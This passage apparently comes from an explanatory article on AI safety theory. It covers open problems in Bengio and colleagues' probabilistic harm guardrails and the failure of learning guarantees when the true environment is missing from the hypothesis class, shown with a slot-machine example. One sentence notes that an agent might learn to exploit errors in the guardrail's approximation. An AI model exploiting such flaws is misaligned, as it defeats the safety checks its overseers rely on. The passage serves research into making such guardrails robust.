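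Bengio and colleagues list other open problems. One is turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a definite probability. Another is finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis quickly enough. A practical guardrail would also have to approximate the probabilities, perhaps with a neural network, and the agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation.

### When the truth is missing from the class

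The pessimistic agent, the imitator and the guardrail for changing environments all need the truth to be among their hypotheses. The universal class includes every computable environment, but no one can calculate its posterior weights. A class small enough for a computer to handle may leave out the true environment.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly a policy can then fail. Suppose every hypothesis is a slot machine, so that each observation depends only on the latest action and chance. One action is always worse than the other, and the policy takes the worse one for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. On a machine that gives each observation with probability 1/2, this leads to only about two bad choices on average, and the expected loss is small on every other slot machine too. But if the observations in the true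 environment alternate forever, the policy takes the worse action at every step.
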